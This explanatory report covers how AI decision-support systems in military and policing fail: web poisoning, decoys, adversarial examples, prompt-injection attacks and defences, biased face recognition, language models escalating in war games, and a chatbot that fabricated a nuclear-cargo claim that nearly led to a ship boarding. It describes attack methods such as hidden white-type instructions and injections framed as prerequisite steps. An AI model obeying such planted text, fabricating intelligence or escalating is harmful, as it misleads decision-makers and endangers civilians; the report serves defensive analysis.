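DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its evidence doesn't support that much certainty. Llama's training data ended before the network published most of its articles, so the researchers couldn't test for them. Forty thousand pages is also a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion items in each monthly crawl. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a small number of documents can matter, but no other text competed with their trigger phrase. Articles about the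 war in Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other coverage, so they probably have less effect, except on subjects that nobody else writes about.

An agency that discovers a planted site can block it in searches the same day, but removing what a model has already learned from it requires costly retraining. Blocklists also lag behind a network that can cheaply register new addresses. Searching only approved sources is safer, but the analyst loses the local newspapers and social-media posts that are often first to report something.

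### Decoys, camouflage and false signals

An adversary can deceive a sensor without knowing anything about AI. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies moored dummy landing craft in English ports to make German commanders expect an invasion elsewhere. A decoy truck fools a vision model in the same way. The image is genuine and the label fits the shape, so it is fair to say the model worked correctly. Camouflage hides real vehicles, so the operator sees an empty road.

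In spoofing, the attacker sends a false signal. Ships broadcast their own identity and position by radio, so a crew can broadcast another ship's instead. A transmitter near a satellite-navigation receiver can imitate the satellites and give the receiver a false location. The operator sees a ship or a drone moving along a plausible track. Software that combines public ship and flight data, like the software the Chinese firm used to search for US warships, takes in any false information in those broadcasts.

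Face verification has the best field data of the cases in the NIST taxonomy. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, held up pictures of others or used deepfakes. The count covers only the attempts the company caught. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had got past the check with wigs and fake driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

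A second sensor that measures something different helps more against a good decoy than a closer look at the footage, because the decoy was built to fool people as well. A plywood truck has no warm engine, and a ship that reports a false position still appears on radar where it really is. This takes extra equipment and time over the target. If the opponent puts a heater in the plywood truck, the two sensors are no longer independent checks in the sense of the scanner example. Still, each added sensor makes the decoy more expensive, until it would be cheaper to use a real truck.

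Feeding a model several kinds of data doesn't guarantee protection from attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which models combining images and text resisted attacks better, and others in which attackers altered the images and the text at once.

### Small changes that flip a classifier

An evasion attack exploits the way a model turns an image into a score. A simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a learned weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. It reports a truck when the total is above zero, and a certain truck scores 1. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which most people wouldn't notice. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, to −1, so the classifier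 no longer reports the truck.

Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel itself out and shift the total by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore pass every test with grainy or blurred pictures and still fail against an attacker. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work on them.

The calculation is easiest for someone who has the model itself. An attacker who can only send it images and see the answers can often succeed in fewer than 1,000 tries. An attacker with no access can train a substitute and use it to plan the attack, because different models tend to make related mistakes. Keeping a targeting model secret makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

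Attackers in the field usually can't edit a drone's video, so they have to alter the object being filmed. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on the signs. Such changes have to work at different distances and angles and in different light, which is much harder than altering a file.

Evidence of real attackers using these calculations is scarce. One team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The sample left out pages that fooled the detector completely, so it can't show how often more sophisticated methods succeed. Researchers have evaded commercial malware and email filters, but Vassilev and colleagues class those cases as demonstrations rather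 than real attacks.

A person who looks at the altered picture will usually still see a truck and can correct the label. That protection is lost when the attack stops the software from drawing a box around the truck.

Three defences have held up reasonably well. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training data, but it requires more computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Randomised smoothing labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a certain size. The guarantee covers only some images, and it does not extend to changes as large as a tarpaulin over a truck. Formal verification proves that no small change can flip a label, but it is too slow for large models. Many other defences have failed. One group of researchers bypassed ten methods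 for detecting altered images, and another defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which only requires writing something the model will eventually read. For example, a report from a captured laptop might contain a line in white type instructing any AI reader to describe a depot as disused. A person skimming the page would miss the line, but the model might follow it.

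*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these injections succeed through a public contest with prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted only if the model's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message has to make the assistant mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

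Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages don't reflect an attacker's freedom to choose which scenario to target. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on this type of attack, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess. However, attacks that worked on the most resistant model also worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, so an opponent can develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

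Newer models resist prompt injection better, though their results vary widely. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for such attacks.

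The risk from an attack depends as much on the model's task as on which model it is. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30, so attacks probably failed every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. An agency therefore needs figures for its own setting and for a persistent attacker.

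Developers have proposed many defences, but most are weaker than published tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules. Most of the original tests had used fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using software that generated, scored and improved candidate texts, and a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence marks the trusted text so that the model pays it more attention, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. Success rates against these two rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones. One successful text presented the attacker's task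 as a step that the model had to complete before the user's, so repeating the user's request did not stop it.

Controls outside the model have done better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held through 15,000 attacks was ordinary code that checked each answer for the secrets before releasing it.

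Another approach limits what the model can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts a model's use of tools with rules the model can't override. An adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but the researchers tried only one hand-made design. With Progent, the share of tasks the system completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in a messaging application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in an office one, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to the model. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates fresh attacks for each defence, found a similar trade-off. The most effective defence, CaMeL, reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of five models.

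These results apply only partly to decision support. Code can check an answer for a known password, and rules can stop a model from deleting files, but neither can detect that a summary has left out the depot. A slanted recommendation does harm through its wording, which rules about tools don't cover.

A design that Vassilev and colleagues mention is more promising here. It lets models deal with untrusted material only through narrow, well-defined channels. An agency could have one model read each document separately and return only short answers to fixed questions, such as the place, the date and the vehicles seen. An instruction planted in one document could then falsify the answers about that document but couldn't suppress the answers about the others. This design needs more computing and loses any information the fixed questions don't cover.

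Hidden instructions are common on the web and mostly crude. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 cases, about 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The aims included disrupting AI crawlers, improving a company's reputation and influencing hiring software. When the team tried such instructions on 13 models, smaller models obeyed in up to 8% of tests. Google scanned a public web archive and found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and experiments by website owners, though the number of cases it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed the case closest to a security decision, a web page with hidden instructions meant to get an advertisement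 past an AI reviewer.

These surveys could not have found an instruction planted in a captured file or sent to one embassy's inbox, so they provide little evidence about the attacks intelligence services face. Skilled attacks are also becoming easier to mount. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI models as the attackers and found that more capable models were more effective, partly because they were better at rewording an instruction so that the target model didn't treat it as suspicious.

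## How biased data and models distort recommendations

An AI system can make the same kind of error for months even if no opponent has tampered with it. This kind of bias comes mostly from choices that seemed reasonable at the time.

### How bias gets in

An army might want software that spots the trucks of an armed group whose fighters wear no uniforms. If the developer trains the model on drone footage mostly from northern roads that drones already watched, the data may contain thousands of northern vehicles but only a few dozen southern ones. The model will then classify southern vehicles by patterns learned from northern ones. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, gives the example of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because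 its training images included none. Too many examples can also do harm. If the web holds more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a model trained on them may flag black people more readily.

The people who label the footage can also introduce bias. An analyst who knows that a clip comes from the hour before a raid will tend to label the men in it as fighters, and might label the same men as civilians in a clip of a market. The model learns these habits while it learns to recognize objects such as trucks. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem if the same analysts labeled the test clips, because the model scores well by repeating their mistakes.

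No sensor measures hostility, so the developer also needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. SIPRI discusses prepaid phone use as one possible proxy. Suppose 80% of fighters and 20% of civilians use prepaid phones, and one adult in 200 is a fighter. Among 10,000 adults, 40 fighters and 1,990 civilians have prepaid phones, so only 2% of the people who match the proxy are fighters. In a poor district where 80% of civilians also use prepaid phones, the proxy doesn't help distinguish fighters from civilians. Armed forces used proxies before AI. SIPRI (2024) cites research on forces that treated men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. A learning system can add proxies that nobody chose, because it picks up any pattern that separates the labelled examples.

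Software is also used in places its developers didn't plan for. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Many algorithms confused East Asian faces far more often than European ones, but several algorithms from China didn't, which suggests that the faces used in training are one cause. War can also change a population after a model is built. SIPRI cites figures showing that people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during a conflict, so a model of who lives in a town goes out of date as the fighting continues.

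Finally, the software's output can determine the data it is trained on next. Suppose ten of the group's trucks use each of two roads every week, and a drone spends 60% of its hours over the northern road and the rest over the southern one. It finds six trucks in the north and four in the south. If planners divide each week's hours in proportion to the previous week's finds, the split stays at 60 to 40, and the records never show that the roads are equally busy. If they instead send the drone only where it found more trucks, it will find ten in the north the following week and none in the south. A model trained on those records would learn to treat trucks on the southern road as harmless.

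### Bias and the law of armed conflict

SIPRI defines bias in military AI as a system's unintended inclination towards or against certain people or groups in a way that is systemic and unfair. This excludes a system built to look for one type of enemy tank, because its preference is intentional. SIPRI also sets aside cases where bias makes a system overlook enemy fighters, such as women when the training images showed only men, because these errors pose no humanitarian risk. Commanders would still want to count these errors, because the missed fighters could attack their troops.

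The analysis draws on published research, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases, so it can show how bias might lead to unlawful attacks, but not how often it does.

Bias that makes civilians look like fighters threatens distinction, the duty to attack only military targets. Men carrying rifles may be hunting or celebrating. Workshop participants thought the danger was greater for buildings that are military only because of how they are used, such as a temporary command post, than for a weapons depot, because the software has to interpret the people going in and out. Worshippers arriving at a house could look like staff arriving at a headquarters. A system that recognises only raised arms as surrender may miss other gestures, and fighters surrender too rarely for the training data to contain many examples.

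Bias that undercounts civilians can undermine the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. If the software uses phone activity to count civilians and only one resident in four has an active phone, it will count ten people in a block of 40. The commander may weigh the gain honestly and still approve an attack that the true figure would have ruled out. The law judges what the commander could reasonably have foreseen, so the question afterwards would be whether anyone should have known the count was low.

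Bias creates the clearest legal exposure under the duty to take precautions. SIPRI argues that this duty may extend to the design of the system, so a developer who takes data only from Western media could breach it. A user who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking the target also breaches it. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough for a breach, without proof of intent. Measuring bias changes the legal position, because once a test shows that a system misreads one group, its owner can hardly call similar errors unforeseeable.

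Some lawyers hold that the law gives armies wide discretion over which signs they use to identify a target, while others say that generalised profiles can't replace an assessment of the individual. The law also bans "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits, in the treatment of prisoners and others in an army's power, but it is unsettled whether the ban covers targeting.

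SIPRI's main remedy is training data that matches the place where the system will be used. Collecting that data means watching the people there more closely to learn how they dress, travel and use their phones.

### Measured differences in police face search

The best public measurements come from policing, where testers can recruit volunteers whose identities they know. The most detailed study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software searched for 401 volunteers, from agencies for actors and extras or from the police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs split evenly between six groups by sex and ethnicity. The collection also held a reference picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914.

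When the right person was in the collection, the software ranked that person first in all but three searches. The harder case is when the person is not in the collection, because any name the software returns is wrong. Raising the minimum similarity score for a match reduces these errors. When the person was absent, a third of searches returned a false match at a minimum of 0.7, 2.7% did at 0.8, and none did at 0.9. But a higher minimum also rejects correct matches. The share of searches that found the right person fell from 99.8% at 0.7 to 91.9% at 0.9.

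| Group | False matches at threshold 0.8, person not in collection | Right person found at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes the false matches that disproportionately affected Black women, but the software then misses 17% of the Black men it should find, compared with 1% of the Asian men. The table's 5.5% false match rate for Black volunteers as a whole is misleading because it doesn't reflect the rate for either the women or the men.

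Newspapers reported that the software falsely matches Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women is so low that a single volunteer probably accounts for all of it, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

A false match usually harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the stranger in the CCTV still. Who is harmed depends heavily on whom the police search for. When the laboratory weighted its results by arrest numbers, Black women were about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7. That share could be different in the real database, which doesn't hold equal numbers from each group.

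British police have had to choose between false matches and missed ones. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and then ordered a match threshold high enough to greatly reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change within weeks.

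How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the match threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven correct matches in a hundred. The three-quarters drop in leads in police use suggests either that most of the lost leads were false or that CCTV stills score much lower than the laboratory's good photographs. Police records can't show which explanation is right. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a 2026 inspection which found that forces often lacked the data to judge what the searches contributed, although they request more than 300,000 a year.

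A better algorithm eases the trade-off. Cognitec says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions of its software have much less bias. The government has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports how it performed on the same volunteers. Over a range of thresholds, the Idemia algorithm found everyone and made no false matches. Outside that range, gaps between groups returned, and at a much stricter setting it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The perfect score is also weaker evidence for any one group than it seems. Even if the software confused one Black woman in 20 with someone else, a sample of 60 would include none of these women about one time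 in 20.

Unequal detection can matter even without false matches. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition vans after University of Cambridge researchers tested them with nearly 200 recruits during a deployment. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. A white suspect was therefore more likely to pass undetected. The force believes an update has fixed the problem.

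### Wrongful arrests

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a false facial recognition match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Police arrested Robert Dillon, the man in the title, for a crime in a city he had never visited. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, where she had never been (ACLU, *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*). Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about six months in jail on a warrant from North Dakota. Her lawsuit alleges that police had no evidence to corroborate the match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

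The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most of the known victims of false arrests are not white. That fits the laboratory results, but the 15 cases can't be used to measure the software's bias, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many false arrests never came to light, and police may search for some groups more than others. In Britain, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, and inspectors later couldn't establish whether bias had contributed to any.

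The arrests also required a second mistake, treating a ranked list of lookalikes as proof. A match does not legally count as evidence of identification, but about a third of the officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

### What an average hides

Suppose software at an airport picks travellers for questioning and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That average is consistent with a rate of 0.5% for the 90% of travellers in the majority and 5.5% for the 10% in a minority:

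0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 0.45% + 0.55% = 1%

Of every 1,000 false flags, 550 fall on minority travellers, who are 11 times as likely as majority travellers to be questioned without cause. A flag is also less reliable for minority travellers. If one traveller in 1,000 is a smuggler in each group and the software catches 99% of them, about one in six flagged majority travellers is a smuggler, compared with about one in 56 flagged minority travellers. The officer sees the same red light for both, even though an action threshold of 10% would justify stopping only the majority traveller.

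To find this out, testers need cases with known answers, sorted by group, and enough of them in the smallest group. For an error rate p, the number of independent cases that fixes it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

A random sample of 1,000 harmless travellers contains about 100 from the minority. If the system wrongly flags 5.5% of them, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 2,000 minority travellers. A random sample would need 20,000 people to include that many, so testers recruit minority travellers on purpose. Showing that the minority's rate is no worse than the majority's 0.5% takes about 600 minority travellers with no false flags.

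These numbers refer to people, and extra photographs of the same people add less information than photographs of new people would. A woman whose face resembles someone else's tends to produce a false match in photo after photo. The 60 Black women in the British test supplied nearly 590 searches. If those searches had been independent, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted the result, would have been about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, which is what about 130 independent searches would give.

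Routine records are a poor substitute for such a test. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that ten of 2,077 alerts from London's live cameras in 2024–25 were false. Ten errors are too few to compare error rates between groups, and the alerts don't include people the cameras missed.

If testers find that the software wrongly flags some ethnic groups more often than others, they could equalise the rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. The software would then have to classify travellers by ethnicity and treat the same score differently for each group, which discrimination law may forbid. Separate thresholds would also change how many smugglers the software misses in each group. Training on more minority faces avoids this trade-off, though it takes longer than changing the thresholds.

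### Language models and escalation

A language model that drafts options for a commander can also be biased, for example towards force. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested for this bias in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They simulated eight countries, each run by a copy of the same model, which chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested showed some escalation. The simulated countries tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

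Payne ran a similar test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some moves reduced the violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

These war-game results are poor forecasts of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the list of moves, and including nuclear strikes on the list makes a model more likely to choose them. Training text includes many thrillers and war histories, so a model in a simulated crisis may follow the plot of one. Real decision-support systems advise people, while the models in these games play heads of state. Human players also escalate in war games, because their choices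 don't kill anyone.

Lamparth and colleagues addressed that last objection in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by giving national-security experts and players simulated by AI models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models' choices could be more aggressive and changed significantly when the scenario did. This sensitivity matters more to a user than the models' average bias, because staff can allow for advice that leans the same way every time but not for advice that changes with the wording. An agency can test for this by giving its own model several differently worded briefings on the same crisis.

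### How bias differs from attack

Bias is more predictable than an attack, because an opponent chooses an attack's timing and target. Face recognition software that confused certain women with other people in a test will keep producing false matches for them unless someone changes the software or the threshold. Police can therefore measure the problem in advance and set rules for it.

An opponent who learns of a consistent bias can exploit it. Suppose software that looks for couriers misses 5% of the men and 80% of the women because its training videos showed mostly men. If one courier in ten is a woman, it misses 12.5% of couriers overall. If the group sending the couriers learns of the bias and uses women for nine trips in ten, the software misses 72.5%.

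Publishing error rates by group lets the people affected see what errors they face, but it also helps smugglers choose whom to hire. The Home Office and the police chiefs have published the laboratory's figures but refuse to disclose the threshold in use. This makes the bias slightly harder to exploit, but it also prevents outsiders from working out which of the published figures apply.

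## Tracing the evidence behind a recommendation

A system's error rate, even broken down by group, can't show whether it is right about the one truck on the screen. To judge that, someone has to trace the recommendation back to its evidence. This requires provenance, a record of where each piece of evidence came from, when, and what people or software did to it. Twice during the 2026 war with Iran, several people in the US military passed along a false claim without tracing it to its source. One claim ended in a strike on a school, and the other nearly ended in the armed boarding of a Chinese ship.

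### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The evidence points to American Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, the United States had not admitted harming civilians as of June, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

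Airwars counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded by tracing victims by name and reconstructing family trees. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, 182 people in total. In June, Bloomberg reported about 120 children and nearly 200 people killed in total. In September, it reported at least 123 children and more than 150 people. Arab News gives 168 as the total, which may be the Iranian figure for children mistaken for the total.

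The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, which an Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted in April. The public knows its findings only through officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, and nobody outside the government can check their accounts against the document. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was to blame. In September, the United Nations said it had sufficient grounds to consider the strike a war crime, according to *Провал розвідки і технологій* in the Ukrainian outlet Focus.

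The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show the school and the base on one site in 2013, and a fence between them and a separate school entrance in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a July report by CNN. A playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack. US targeting files still listed the building as a naval facility.

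In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Bloomberg, via the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

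That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Government auditors found "long-standing deficiencies" in it in 2020, and its replacement is years late. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still makes MIDB the authoritative source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. One wrong entry can put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

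The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the opening attack and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, which would normally have taken much longer. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed targets. They remained highly confident throughout that the Minab site was military.

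Other checks failed or never happened. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, so either the school wasn't among them or the vetting missed the error.

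Civilian-harm teams might also have caught it. They help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists that include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

Some military personnel had also expected Maven to point out outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. If both accounts are right, the users and the supplier each thought checking the records was the other's job. Public accounts don't show whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed along an entry that people had made years earlier.

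Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, broadly agrees. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. Some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old, which supports their view.

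That leaves open how much the software contributed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Staff could hardly have prepared 1,000 targets in the time they had without such software. A shorter list might have left out the school or given staff more time to look at it.

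### The Chinese cargo ship

The false claim in the Minab case was old and came from people, whereas the one in the ship case came from a chatbot and reached a boarding party while the war was still going on. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the ship episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The familiar format apparently made the claim look like conventional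 intelligence (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials reexamined the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

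CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The choice of product may matter little, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The unknown cargo matters more, because without that information outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous item, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, or invented the link. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the interpretation was wrong. The Pentagon didn't comment.

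The officials who stopped the boarding deserve credit, but their check came very late, and the public accounts don't show whether a rule required it or somebody happened to be suspicious. One source said chatbots had produced similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Officials also described pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and said no single standard exists for verifying AI output.

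### Dates and original documents

The quickest check is the age of the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the sites in a target database change use each year. After seven years without an update, about 13% of the entries are wrong. If a strike requires 99% confidence that a site is still military, an entry becomes too old after about six months, even if it was certainly correct at first. Different kinds of site need different limits, because a missile silo changes use less often than an office building.

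The relevant date is when someone last judged what the site was, which can be much earlier than the date of the newest picture. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery of Minab, which would date from about 2019. The fence was there by 2016, so even those pictures probably showed it. A "last reviewed" date can mislead too, because staff reviewed the building repeatedly and left the entry unchanged.

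An agency could block an old entry until an analyst confirms it, instead of showing a warning that a hurried officer can dismiss. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three eight-hour days for 21 analysts. Obtaining new imagery can take far longer. Starting in 2017, US intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand North Korean targets with new satellite pictures and other intelligence. A quicker first pass would compare every entry with public maps and send mismatches to a person, an approach the Pentagon began pursuing in June 2026. Public maps can also be wrong or falsified by an opponent, so a match shouldn't count as confirmation.

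The next step is to trace the original source. For the ship, that was the manifest and the intercepts, two steps removed from the report that commanders read. For the school, it was the evidence behind the old military classification. In both cases, the later documents added authority but no evidence.

Claims also change as people repeat them. In CNN's account, the false report concerned components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship. TechRadar's headline changed the components to "nuclear arms on board", while Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described the planned boarding as a near attack. Someone who read only these versions would think the danger was greater than CNN reported.

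Software can shorten the search by linking each statement in an assessment to the passage behind it. But a model can cite a real manifest and still misread it, so someone who understands cargo documents has to read the passage too. If the officer who must act is not cleared to see the intercept, someone who is cleared should check it and sign the result.

### When several reports copy one source

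Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a house is an armed group's command post, and three reports then say that it is. Each report is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19, or a probability of 77%

If all three reports copy one source, the odds rise only once:

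1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or a probability of 17%

The analyst has the same three documents in both cases. Five independent reports of this strength would bring the probability to about 98%, and a sixth would raise it just enough to meet a 99% threshold.

Usually the analyst doesn't know whether the reports are copies, and even a small suspicion matters. Suppose each source would report a command post 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't, which is the same four-to-one ratio. If there is a one-in-ten chance that two of the reports simply repeat the third, the probability drops from 77% to 51%. At a one-in-two chance, it drops to 25%, close to the 17% that a single report would give. The drop is this large because three independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so if the claim is false, the reports most likely agree because two of them repeat the third's error.

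Similarly, several kinds of specialist reviewed the Minab site and agreed that it was military, but as far as the public accounts show, they all relied on the same classification. A lawyer who accepts the database entry and confirms that a naval facility is a lawful target has checked the law but not the entry, so the lawyer's approval is not further evidence that the building is a naval facility.

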